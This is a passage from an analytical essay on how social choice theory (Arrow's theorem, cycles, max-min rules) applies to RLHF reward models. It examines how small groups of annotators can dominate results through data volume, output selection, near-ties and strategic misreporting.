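Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three outputs in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in two thirds of comparisons. Condorcet's profile produces exactly these shares. To match them, each output's score would have to exceed the next one's by log 2. The three differences would then add up to 3 log 2, but differences around a cycle always add up to 0. The best fit gives all three outputs the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

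Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the annotator pool grows. That probability must also depend on the number of outputs, because with three outputs and all rankings equally likely, the probability of a majority cycle approaches only about 9% as the pool grows. It comes close to 1 only when there are many outputs.

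Dong and colleagues also study how a reward model's description of the outputs affects what it can represent. A reward model first converts each output into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then calculates a score from it. Outputs with the same embedding must have the same score. Dong and colleagues compare the model's loss with that of an ideal predictor that knows every win rate, and they split the difference into two parts:

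- The embedding loss arises when the embedding merges outputs that annotators distinguish.
- The agreement cost arises when no set of scores can match the win rates that remain visible after merging. Cycles are one cause.

A very coarse embedding hides all cycles because it merges everything, and finer embeddings reveal more of them. In experiments with joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers, finer embeddings had a lower embedding loss but a higher agreement cost. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate size.

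Cycles alone cannot explain why the total would rise again. If a finer embedding preserves all the distinctions of a coarser one, the developers can still give equal scores to the outputs that the coarser embedding merged, so the lowest achievable loss cannot increase. Any rise in the total must come from how the developers fit or restrict the scores.

Some researchers avoid single scores. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) discusses preference models that can represent cycles. These more flexible models can need more data. When single scores do describe the preferences, every comparison involving an output helps to estimate its score, as *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) explains. A model that estimates every pair separately learns about a pair only from comparisons of those two outputs.

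A model without single scores can choose outputs using a maximal lottery, which picks them at random with probabilities set so that no other lottery beats it on average. For Dong and colleagues' cycle, it gives each output a probability of one third. In the example with 60%, 30% and 10%, it always chooses a, because a majority prefers a to each of the others. Arrow's theorem in its usual form does not apply to this method, because the method produces a lottery rather than a ranking.

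### Mishra's conclusion and the differences from voting

Mishra is right that Arrow's theorem would apply to a rule that took complete rankings from annotators and met all of Arrow's other conditions. His conclusion that such a rule must give one annotator all the decision-making power is slightly too strong, because other annotators may decide when that annotator is indifferent.

Mishra also infers that no unique voting rule can treat all annotators equally. But Arrow's theorem does not concern uniqueness, and many rules treat annotators equally, including the Borda count and the Copeland rule, which both violate IIA. Under the theorem, developers only have to choose which condition to give up. Because different choices can lead to different results, Mishra's proposal that developers disclose their voting rules still makes sense.

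One of Mishra's examples shows how a reward model can avoid a dictator. Suppose 30% of annotators rank three outputs a, b, c, another 45% rank them b, c, a, and 25% rank them c, a, b. Output b has the most first places, and the majorities form a cycle, with 55% preferring a to b, 75% preferring b to c and 70% preferring c to a. Mishra is therefore wrong to write that plurality rule selects a and majority rule selects b. Average win rates are 60% for b, 47.5% for c and 42.5% for a, so standard fitting gives the order b, c, a without a dictator. This order puts b first and a last, even though 55% of annotators prefer a to b.

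Mishra calls non-dictatorship a weak requirement, since a rule that gave two annotators all the power would satisfy it. Likewise, showing that no single annotator dictates a standard reward model does not show that a small group has little influence on it.

His second argument uses Amartya Sen's theorem that no rule can accept every profile, satisfy the Pareto condition and give each of at least two people the final say over a private matter of their own. Sen's theorem doesn't require IIA, so the failure of IIA doesn't rebut this argument. But the argument concerns conflicts between individual rights and unanimous preferences, rather than control by a few people.

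Dai and Fleisig warn against a naive reading of Arrow's theorem, on which direct public input would be unworkable. They describe several differences between voting and RLHF:

| | Social choice | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | A fixed, finite set | An endless range of prompts and outputs |
| Input | Often a full ranking from each voter | Comparisons of a few outputs by each annotator |
| Goal | One winner or several | A score for any output, including new ones |
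| Test of success | Conditions like Arrow's, or the benefit to voters | How well the scores predict preferences over new outputs |

They therefore propose changing the conditions to suit RLHF. For example, their version of unanimity covers outputs that nobody has compared and people outside the annotator pool. If everyone prefers one output to another by more than some margin, the difference between the outputs' scores must also exceed that margin.

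Only some of these differences prevent Arrow's theorem from applying. An endless range of outputs doesn't, because the theorem needs unrestricted preferences over only three of them. Drawing annotators from a larger population doesn't either, because the pool itself is still finite. Incomplete rankings take the actual process outside Arrow's model. But even if every annotator ranked every output, standard fitting would violate IIA, so Mishra's conclusion would still not follow.

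Coyne asks whether annotators are voters at all, and describes three roles they might have. They might extend the developers' judgment to new cases, in which case the developers may overrule them and hold the power whatever the aggregation rule. They might instead provide evidence, for example about whether an answer is true, and it could then be reasonable to give experts more weight. Or they might have authority to decide on behalf of the public, if they form a representative group and the developers agree to be bound by their choices. The theorem's logic is the same in each case, but a dictator among annotators is most troubling in the last, because the other annotators were also supposed to have a say.

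### A pool that did meet Arrow's conditions

If 40 annotators rank at least three outputs and the developers replace standard fitting with a rule that meets Arrow's conditions, one of the 40 is a dictator. An invisible dictator, or an endless sequence of ever-smaller decisive groups, would require infinitely many annotators.

The developers might give 10 annotators zero weight, perhaps because they failed a quality check, and require weak Pareto and IIA in the forms that ignore negligible coalitions. Each of the other 30 is then an atom, and by Noguchi's theorem one of them is a dictator. The sizes of their nonzero weights make no difference, so the dictator could be someone who supplied only 1% of the comparisons. If the developers gave the dictator zero weight too, any rule that met the conditions for the remaining 29 would have a dictator among them.

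The number of dictators depends on what counts as an alternative. Dai and Fleisig treat every combination of a prompt and an output as an alternative, so a single ranking covers all prompts. With unrestricted preferences over these alternatives, one annotator would dictate the whole ranking. But annotators usually compare only outputs for the same prompt, so developers could apply a separate rule to each prompt, and each rule could have a different dictator. With 1,000 prompts and 40 annotators, each annotator could dictate the rankings for 25 prompts. The annotators would then have equal influence overall, although only one of them would decide the ranking for any given prompt.

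## How a small group of annotators can control the result

If developers weight annotators equally and collect comparisons of every pair equally often, a small group has little power over a standard reward model. But the group can gain control if it supplies most of the data, if only its members judge certain outputs, or if the other annotators are almost evenly divided. Annotators may also gain influence by misreporting their preferences, and developers design some training objectives to give small groups power.

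### Supplying most of the comparisons

Suppose a share s of the annotators each supply k times as many comparisons as each of the others. Their share of the data is

sk / (sk + 1 − s),

which exceeds one half when s exceeds 1/(k + 1). If k = 9, just over 10% of the annotators supply more than half of the data.

With only two outputs, this group is decisive. With m outputs, it needs the same share as under the Borda count, more than (m − 1)/m, so s must exceed (m − 1)/(k + m − 1):

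| Comparisons per heavy contributor, relative to the others | Two outputs | Three outputs | Ten outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as many | 20% | 33% | 69% |
| 9 times as many | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 49 times as many | 2% | 4% | 16% |
| 99 times as many | 1% | 2% | 8% |

Even when it isn't decisive, a group with more than half of the data can guarantee that x scores above y by choosing x in every comparison that includes x and never choosing y. This assumes that the group's members agree and that the group has the same share of the comparisons for every pair.

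Some well-known datasets are about this uneven. For *WebGPT* (2021), a project on answering questions using a web browser, the top 5 of 56 contractors (8.9%) provided around half of the data. On average, each of the five supplied about ten times as much as each other contractor. The data includes demonstrations as well as comparisons, so their share of the comparisons alone could have been higher or lower.

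Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that when the researchers reviewed their most prolific crowdworkers, roughly 20 of them had supplied about 80% of the data. Anthropic gave every comparison equal weight. If those 20 people agreed and supplied 80% of the comparisons for every pair of outputs, they would be decisive over as many as four outputs.

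It is far from clear that the group controlled the result. If its members had contributed equally and split 11 to 9 on some question, the two sides would have supplied 44% and 36% of the data, and everyone else's 20% could have decided it. Each crowdworker also wrote their own messages to the model and chose between two replies, so usually only one person judged each pair. The group's influence on other conversations depended on how the reward model generalised.

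The survey *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) cites both projects as evidence that very few people shape the behaviour of language models. But the figures are several years old, and we don't know whether they are typical of current commercial models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes industrial practice as closed and lists who supplies the data among its open questions.

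In newer research datasets, contributions can still be uneven and annotator pools very small. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), 170 people labelled Icelandic blog comments for sentiment and similar qualities. The mean number of labels per person was 113.7 and the median was 27.5, so the less active half supplied at most about 12% of the labels. These labels were not preferences between AI outputs, but the same imbalance could arise wherever people choose how much to contribute. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a dataset in which only 18 people made 42,235 comparisons of images of public space. Even if they had all contributed equally, 10 of them would have supplied more than half of the comparisons.

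#### Equal weight per person

The obvious remedy is to give each annotator, rather than each comparison, equal weight, but this makes the estimates noisier. Suppose 10 of 100 annotators supply 90 comparisons each and the other 90 supply 10 each, for a total of 1,800. With equal weight per person, one comparison from a light contributor counts as much as nine from a heavy contributor. If random errors are independent and equally large, the result is about as noisy as one from 1,100 equally weighted comparisons, which is equivalent to discarding almost 40% of the data.

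Equal weighting also requires the developers to know who made each comparison. Someone with several accounts would count several times, and anyone working from a published dataset may be unable to weight annotators equally. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between pools of annotators, HelpSteer2 contains aggregated scores without annotator identities.

Capping the number of comparisons per person would avoid most of these problems, but developers would then have to recruit and train more people. Neither remedy makes the pool representative, because if 18 people from one city have equal weight, the result still reflects only their views.

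### Choosing which outputs to compare

A group can also decide where an output ranks by being the only people who judge it. Suppose 90 of 100 annotators compare only b with c, while the other 10 compare only a with b. The difference between the fitted scores of a and b then depends only on those 10 people. If six of them choose a and four choose b, the score for a is higher by log(6/4), or about 0.41, even if the other 90 would all have preferred b.

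Any six of the 10 are therefore decisive for a against b. Their power comes from how comparisons are assigned, and it doesn't spread to every other pair as it would under an Arrovian rule. If the developers choose the 10 at random, they will often be typical of the pool, but if 40% of the pool prefers a to b, there is still about a 15% chance that at least six of the 10 do.

Whoever selects the outputs can have an even larger effect, because annotators cannot show a preference for an output they never see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested how often this is a problem by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples designed to represent each country. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, with four responses to each. Three responses were written to vary along a known dimension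 of human values, and the fourth was a language model's default answer.

Zhang and colleagues looked at two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from "survival" (an emphasis on physical and economic security) to self-expression. People within each country varied widely on both. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all of their responses leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. They estimate that the models' range covered only 41% of participants' preference scores.

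Developers usually collect preferences by sampling up to four responses to a prompt. With ordinary sampling, a set of four included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time on average, and at least one survival-oriented response 30% of the time. These are estimates, because a language model classified the responses and agreed with the researchers' labels in 80–91% of test cases. Still, an annotator who prefers traditional answers would usually have no way to express that preference, and giving their choices more weight wouldn't help.

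The people who choose the responses are not a coalition in Arrow's sense, because their power doesn't depend on the preferences they report. Their power is closest to blocking power, since they can deny an output the direct support it would have received. A reward model may still give that output a high score because it resembles other outputs. They can sometimes do more than block, as in the earlier example where a selective choice of pairs put b above a even though everyone preferred a.

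In most projects these people are developers rather than annotators. But when annotators write the prompts, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, the most prolific annotators also decide which subjects the data cover.

#### More varied outputs and balanced comparisons

Zhang and colleagues suggest asking one model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and with a survival-oriented response from 30% to 53%. Standard training methods then learned all four kinds of preference better than from ordinary samples, even when the ordinary samples came from 21 different models.

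This remedy largely leaves the choice of values to the model that writes the responses, since the instruction doesn't specify which to include. The researchers could measure the improvement only because they already knew which two dimensions to check. A view that the model doesn't produce and the developers don't think of will still be missing.

If the problem is which pairs annotators judge, developers can collect comparisons of every pair equally often and assign them at random. This quickly becomes expensive, because 4 outputs form 6 pairs but 100 outputs form 4,950. Developers can also change the weight of each comparison. Dong and colleagues report a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that suitable weights can make the fitted scores respect unanimous preferences, and also majority preferences when these form a consistent ranking. But developers would need enough annotators on each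 pair to tell what the majority prefers, and they would still have to decide what to do when majority preferences form a cycle.

### Breaking near-ties

Suppose annotators compare outputs a and b 10,000 times, and a wins 5,010 to 4,990. If 11 of the answers for a had been for b instead, b would have won. If a had won 6,000 to 4,000, 1,001 answers would have had to change. A few people can therefore be pivotal when a contest is close, though they are neither decisive nor blocking.

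In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined leaderboards that rank language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. For each leaderboard, they looked for a small set of votes whose removal would change which model came first. Checking every set would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores.

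On Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, removing 2 of 57,477 votes was enough. For comparison, they ran the same test on basketball and tennis results:

| Data | Results removed | Total | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, language model as judge | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
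| Webdev Arena, human votes | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, language model as judge | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis matches | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

They refitted the scores after each of these removals, so we know that each one changes the leader. Their search may have missed smaller sets.

In the two influential votes on Chatbot Arena, a leading version of GPT-4 unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such votes matter most because fitting makes a model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If the scores give a strong model a 95% chance of beating a weak one, removing a defeat by the weak one lowers the strong model's predicted wins by 0.95 without lowering its actual wins, so its score has to rise to make up the difference. Removing a defeat by an equal opponent lowers its predicted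 wins by only 0.5.

This is good evidence that first place can depend on very few votes, but weaker evidence that a few people could choose the winner. Huang and colleagues picked the votes after seeing all the results, while voters would have to act without knowing how everyone else will vote. The basketball results show that the problem also occurs outside AI. MT-bench was the most stable of the language-model leaderboards, and Huang and colleagues think its expert annotators and carefully designed questions may be the reason. It also compares only six models, and larger gaps between models make any leaderboard more stable.

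The consequences also differ for reward models. In the idealised form of training described earlier, with β = 10, the lead of 5,010 to 4,990 multiplies the ratio of a's probability to b's by only about 1.04. Changing 11 answers would bring this factor to just under 1. Few people would notice the difference in the trained model, whereas the same change would replace the winner on a leaderboard. Near-ties matter more if developers convert each close result into a simple win before training.

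A tie-breaking convention can decide many comparisons. *Whose Gold?* examines MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of them. If the developers count every such split as a win for the second output, the first output wins only when both experts prefer it, so either expert can block it. Whoever chose the convention has then decided about half of the comparisons.

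#### More judges, ties and screening

Asking more people to judge each comparison makes an accidental result less likely. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, a modest gain for three times as much work. Measuring agreement this way means using the researchers' judgment as the standard, which makes sense only if the annotators' role is to extend that judgment.

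Developers could instead declare a tie unless one output leads by some margin. Like the threshold rules discussed earlier, this leaves more pairs undecided. Huang and colleagues suggest using more discriminating prompts and asking annotators how confident they are. But if confident answers count for more, annotators who exaggerate their confidence gain influence.

Some developers remove unusual or disputed answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of 40,476 comparisons, excludes outlying annotations and samples with high disagreement. This can remove mistakes, but a minority's sincere views can also look like outliers. Coyne argues that agreement between annotators is the wrong test if they are there to represent the public, because we shouldn't expect the public to agree.

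It may also be difficult to decide whom to exclude. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistently people answered related questions in a dataset on harmful content. Most were more consistent than chance, but inconsistency varied continuously, with no clear division between good and bad annotators. Any cut-off would therefore be somewhat arbitrary, and moving it could change the result of a close contest.

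### Reporting strategically

We saw earlier that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under almost every rule, including the Borda count. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this problem for annotators who care how the trained model behaves. They assume developers estimate how much each annotator values different outputs and then train the model to maximise the average value.

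In a simplified version of one of their examples, output a is worth 1/2 to each of two annotators, while output b is worth 3/4 to annotator 1 and nothing to annotator 2. The average is 1/2 for a and 3/8 for b, so the developers should choose a. But if annotator 1 answers as though a were worthless, the apparent average for a falls to 1/4 and the developers choose b. Annotator 1 gains 1/4 and annotator 2 loses 1/2.

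Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one existing method, a single strategic annotator can in the worst case make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad for the whole group. The annotator does this by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody really cares about but that tends to accompany things people do care about. MaxMin-RLHF, a method for protecting minorities, can also be manipulated.

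The worst case for a single annotator's influence depends on a method that estimates each person's values separately, so that someone can appear to have very strong preferences. Standard fitting limits this influence because an annotator can only choose one output or the other. If an annotator who prefers b to a supplies a share w of the comparisons for every pair, misreporting can reduce a's lead over b in average win rate by less than w. If 100 annotators contribute equally, one of them can therefore overturn a lead only if it is smaller than one percentage point.

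This bound assumes that developers can set each output's score freely, which they can't in a real reward model. A coordinated group could also have much more influence than one person. In either case, strategic annotators are pivotal rather than decisive, because their success depends on what others report.

The evidence is theoretical, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do not observe annotators misreporting their preferences. Paid annotators may have little interest in the final model, but volunteers who want to change its behaviour have a stronger motive to misreport. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of machine-learning methods for collective decisions, lists strategic manipulation and reliable incentives for truthfulness among the field's open problems.

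#### What it costs to remove the incentive

Removing every incentive to misreport can be worse than accepting some manipulation. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value in the worst case. With 40 annotators, that is 2.5%. The bound holds because such a method must either follow one fixed annotator, which makes that person a dictator, or choose between two fixed outputs.

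Choosing an annotator at random avoids a fixed dictator but can do equally badly. Suppose each of k annotators has a favourite output that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while another output is worth almost 1 to everyone. Following the random annotator gives an average value of 1/k per annotator, while the other output would give almost 1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much weight each annotator gives to each feature of an output, such as length or politeness, and takes the median weight for each feature. To allow for uncertainty, it chooses the model that does best under the least favourable plausible estimates. As with the median voter, exaggerating has little effect. Any remaining gain from misreporting shrinks as each annotator supplies more comparisons.

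Their guarantees hold only if value is a weighted sum of known features and the developers can adjust every feature independently. They also need a lot of data. If the number of annotators doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep one part of the guaranteed error constant.

The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose 51 annotators give longer answers a weight of 0.1 and 49 give them a weight of −1. The average weight is −0.44, but the median is 0.1, so the model will favour longer answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that their method approaches the best average as the number of annotators grows, but that result requires the median to approach the average, which doesn't happen here. The method protects against a small group with extreme reports by giving a bare majority control over each feature.

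### Protecting the worst-off group

The other routes depend on how developers collect or combine data. But developers may also choose an objective that deliberately ignores the size of each group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed one. Their method first fits a separate reward model for each group of annotators. It then trains the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. (Like standard training, it also includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model.)

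They were responding to a real problem with single reward models. Using GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences, they measured how well one reward model predicted each group's choices:

| Larger group to smaller group | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

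At a ratio of 10:1, the reward model predicted the smaller group's choices less accurately than random guessing would have. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how badly a single reward model serves a group with distinctive preferences. The bound rises as the group's share of the population falls.

Their alternative did well against the original language model, winning 57.5% of comparisons on one set of preferences when judged by one group's standards and 60% when judged by the other's. A model trained with a single reward on 10:1 data won 55% and 45%. Protecting the smaller group therefore didn't seem to harm the larger one. But the tests used simulated people and only 50 prompts, so small differences are weak evidence. The preferences may also have been unusually easy to reconcile. In a smaller experiment by the same researchers, one group wanted positive film reviews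 and the other wanted short ones, and a review can easily be both.

#### When the groups' interests conflict

Suppose one group contains 95% of people and the other 5%, and developers must choose between two policies, meaning two ways for the model to behave:

| | Value to the 95% | Value to the 5% | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.875 | 0.4 |
| Policy B | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4975 | 0.45 |

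Max-min chooses B, so in a population of 1,000, 50 people gain 0.05 each and the other 950 lose 0.4 each. The choice would be the same if the smaller group were one person in a million. In the terms used for infinite societies, max-min doesn't ignore a null set unless the developers leave it out of the list of groups.

Averaging can look just as bad in a different case. Suppose policy C gives the larger group 0.9 and the smaller group nothing, while D gives them 0.85 and 0.6. C has the higher average, 0.855 against 0.8375, but it leaves 5% of people with nothing so that everyone else can be slightly better off. Max-min chooses D, and many people would agree. If we want to protect minorities from serious harm, we want a rule that is somewhat insensitive to how many people are in each group.

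Small groups are not decisive under max-min, because the worst-off group can change. If B gave the larger group only 0.35, that group would be worst off under B and the developers would choose A, even though the smaller group prefers B. Each group instead has a conditional veto, meaning it can block any policy that gives it less than the worst-off group would get under some alternative. A group of any size has this veto, including a single person if every person counts as a group, so the choice of which groups to recognise matters a great deal.

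Comparing the groups' values is also difficult because comparisons between outputs reveal only differences between scores. Adding 0.2 to all of the smaller group's scores would fit its choices equally well. Policy A would then give the groups 0.9 and 0.6, while B would give them 0.5 and 0.65, and max-min would choose A. Someone has to decide what counts as zero for each group, and this decision may determine the result. Max-min requires comparing values between people, which Arrow avoided.

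#### Compromises and separate models

Developers could maximise a weighted mix of the average value and the value to the worst-off group. In the example, B wins only if the average has less than about 12% of the weight. With equal weights, A beats B, but D still beats C. However, someone must choose the weights, and no choice is obviously correct.

Coyne notes that weighting by group membership could be reasonable if annotators provide evidence about the community or have authority to represent it. It is harder to justify if annotators are only meant to extend the developers' judgment. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* recommends democratic or jury-based principles for weighting people's views. Under either approach, the developers openly decide how much each group counts, instead of letting the amount of data each group supplied determine it.

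Another option is to train a separate model for each group, so that groups with different preferences needn't compete over one model. Developers must then identify the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues do this by assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, fitting the models again and repeating. In their test, this sorted all the simulated annotators correctly after four rounds. But they had set the number of groups to two in advance, and real people may not fall into a known number of clear groups.

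Separate models also don't help when the same decision must apply to everyone, such as a rule about what a public system may say. And dividing the data makes it easier for a prolific annotator to dominate. Someone who supplies 2% of all comparisons has little influence over a single shared model, but if their group supplies 5% of all comparisons, they provide 40% of the data for that group's model.
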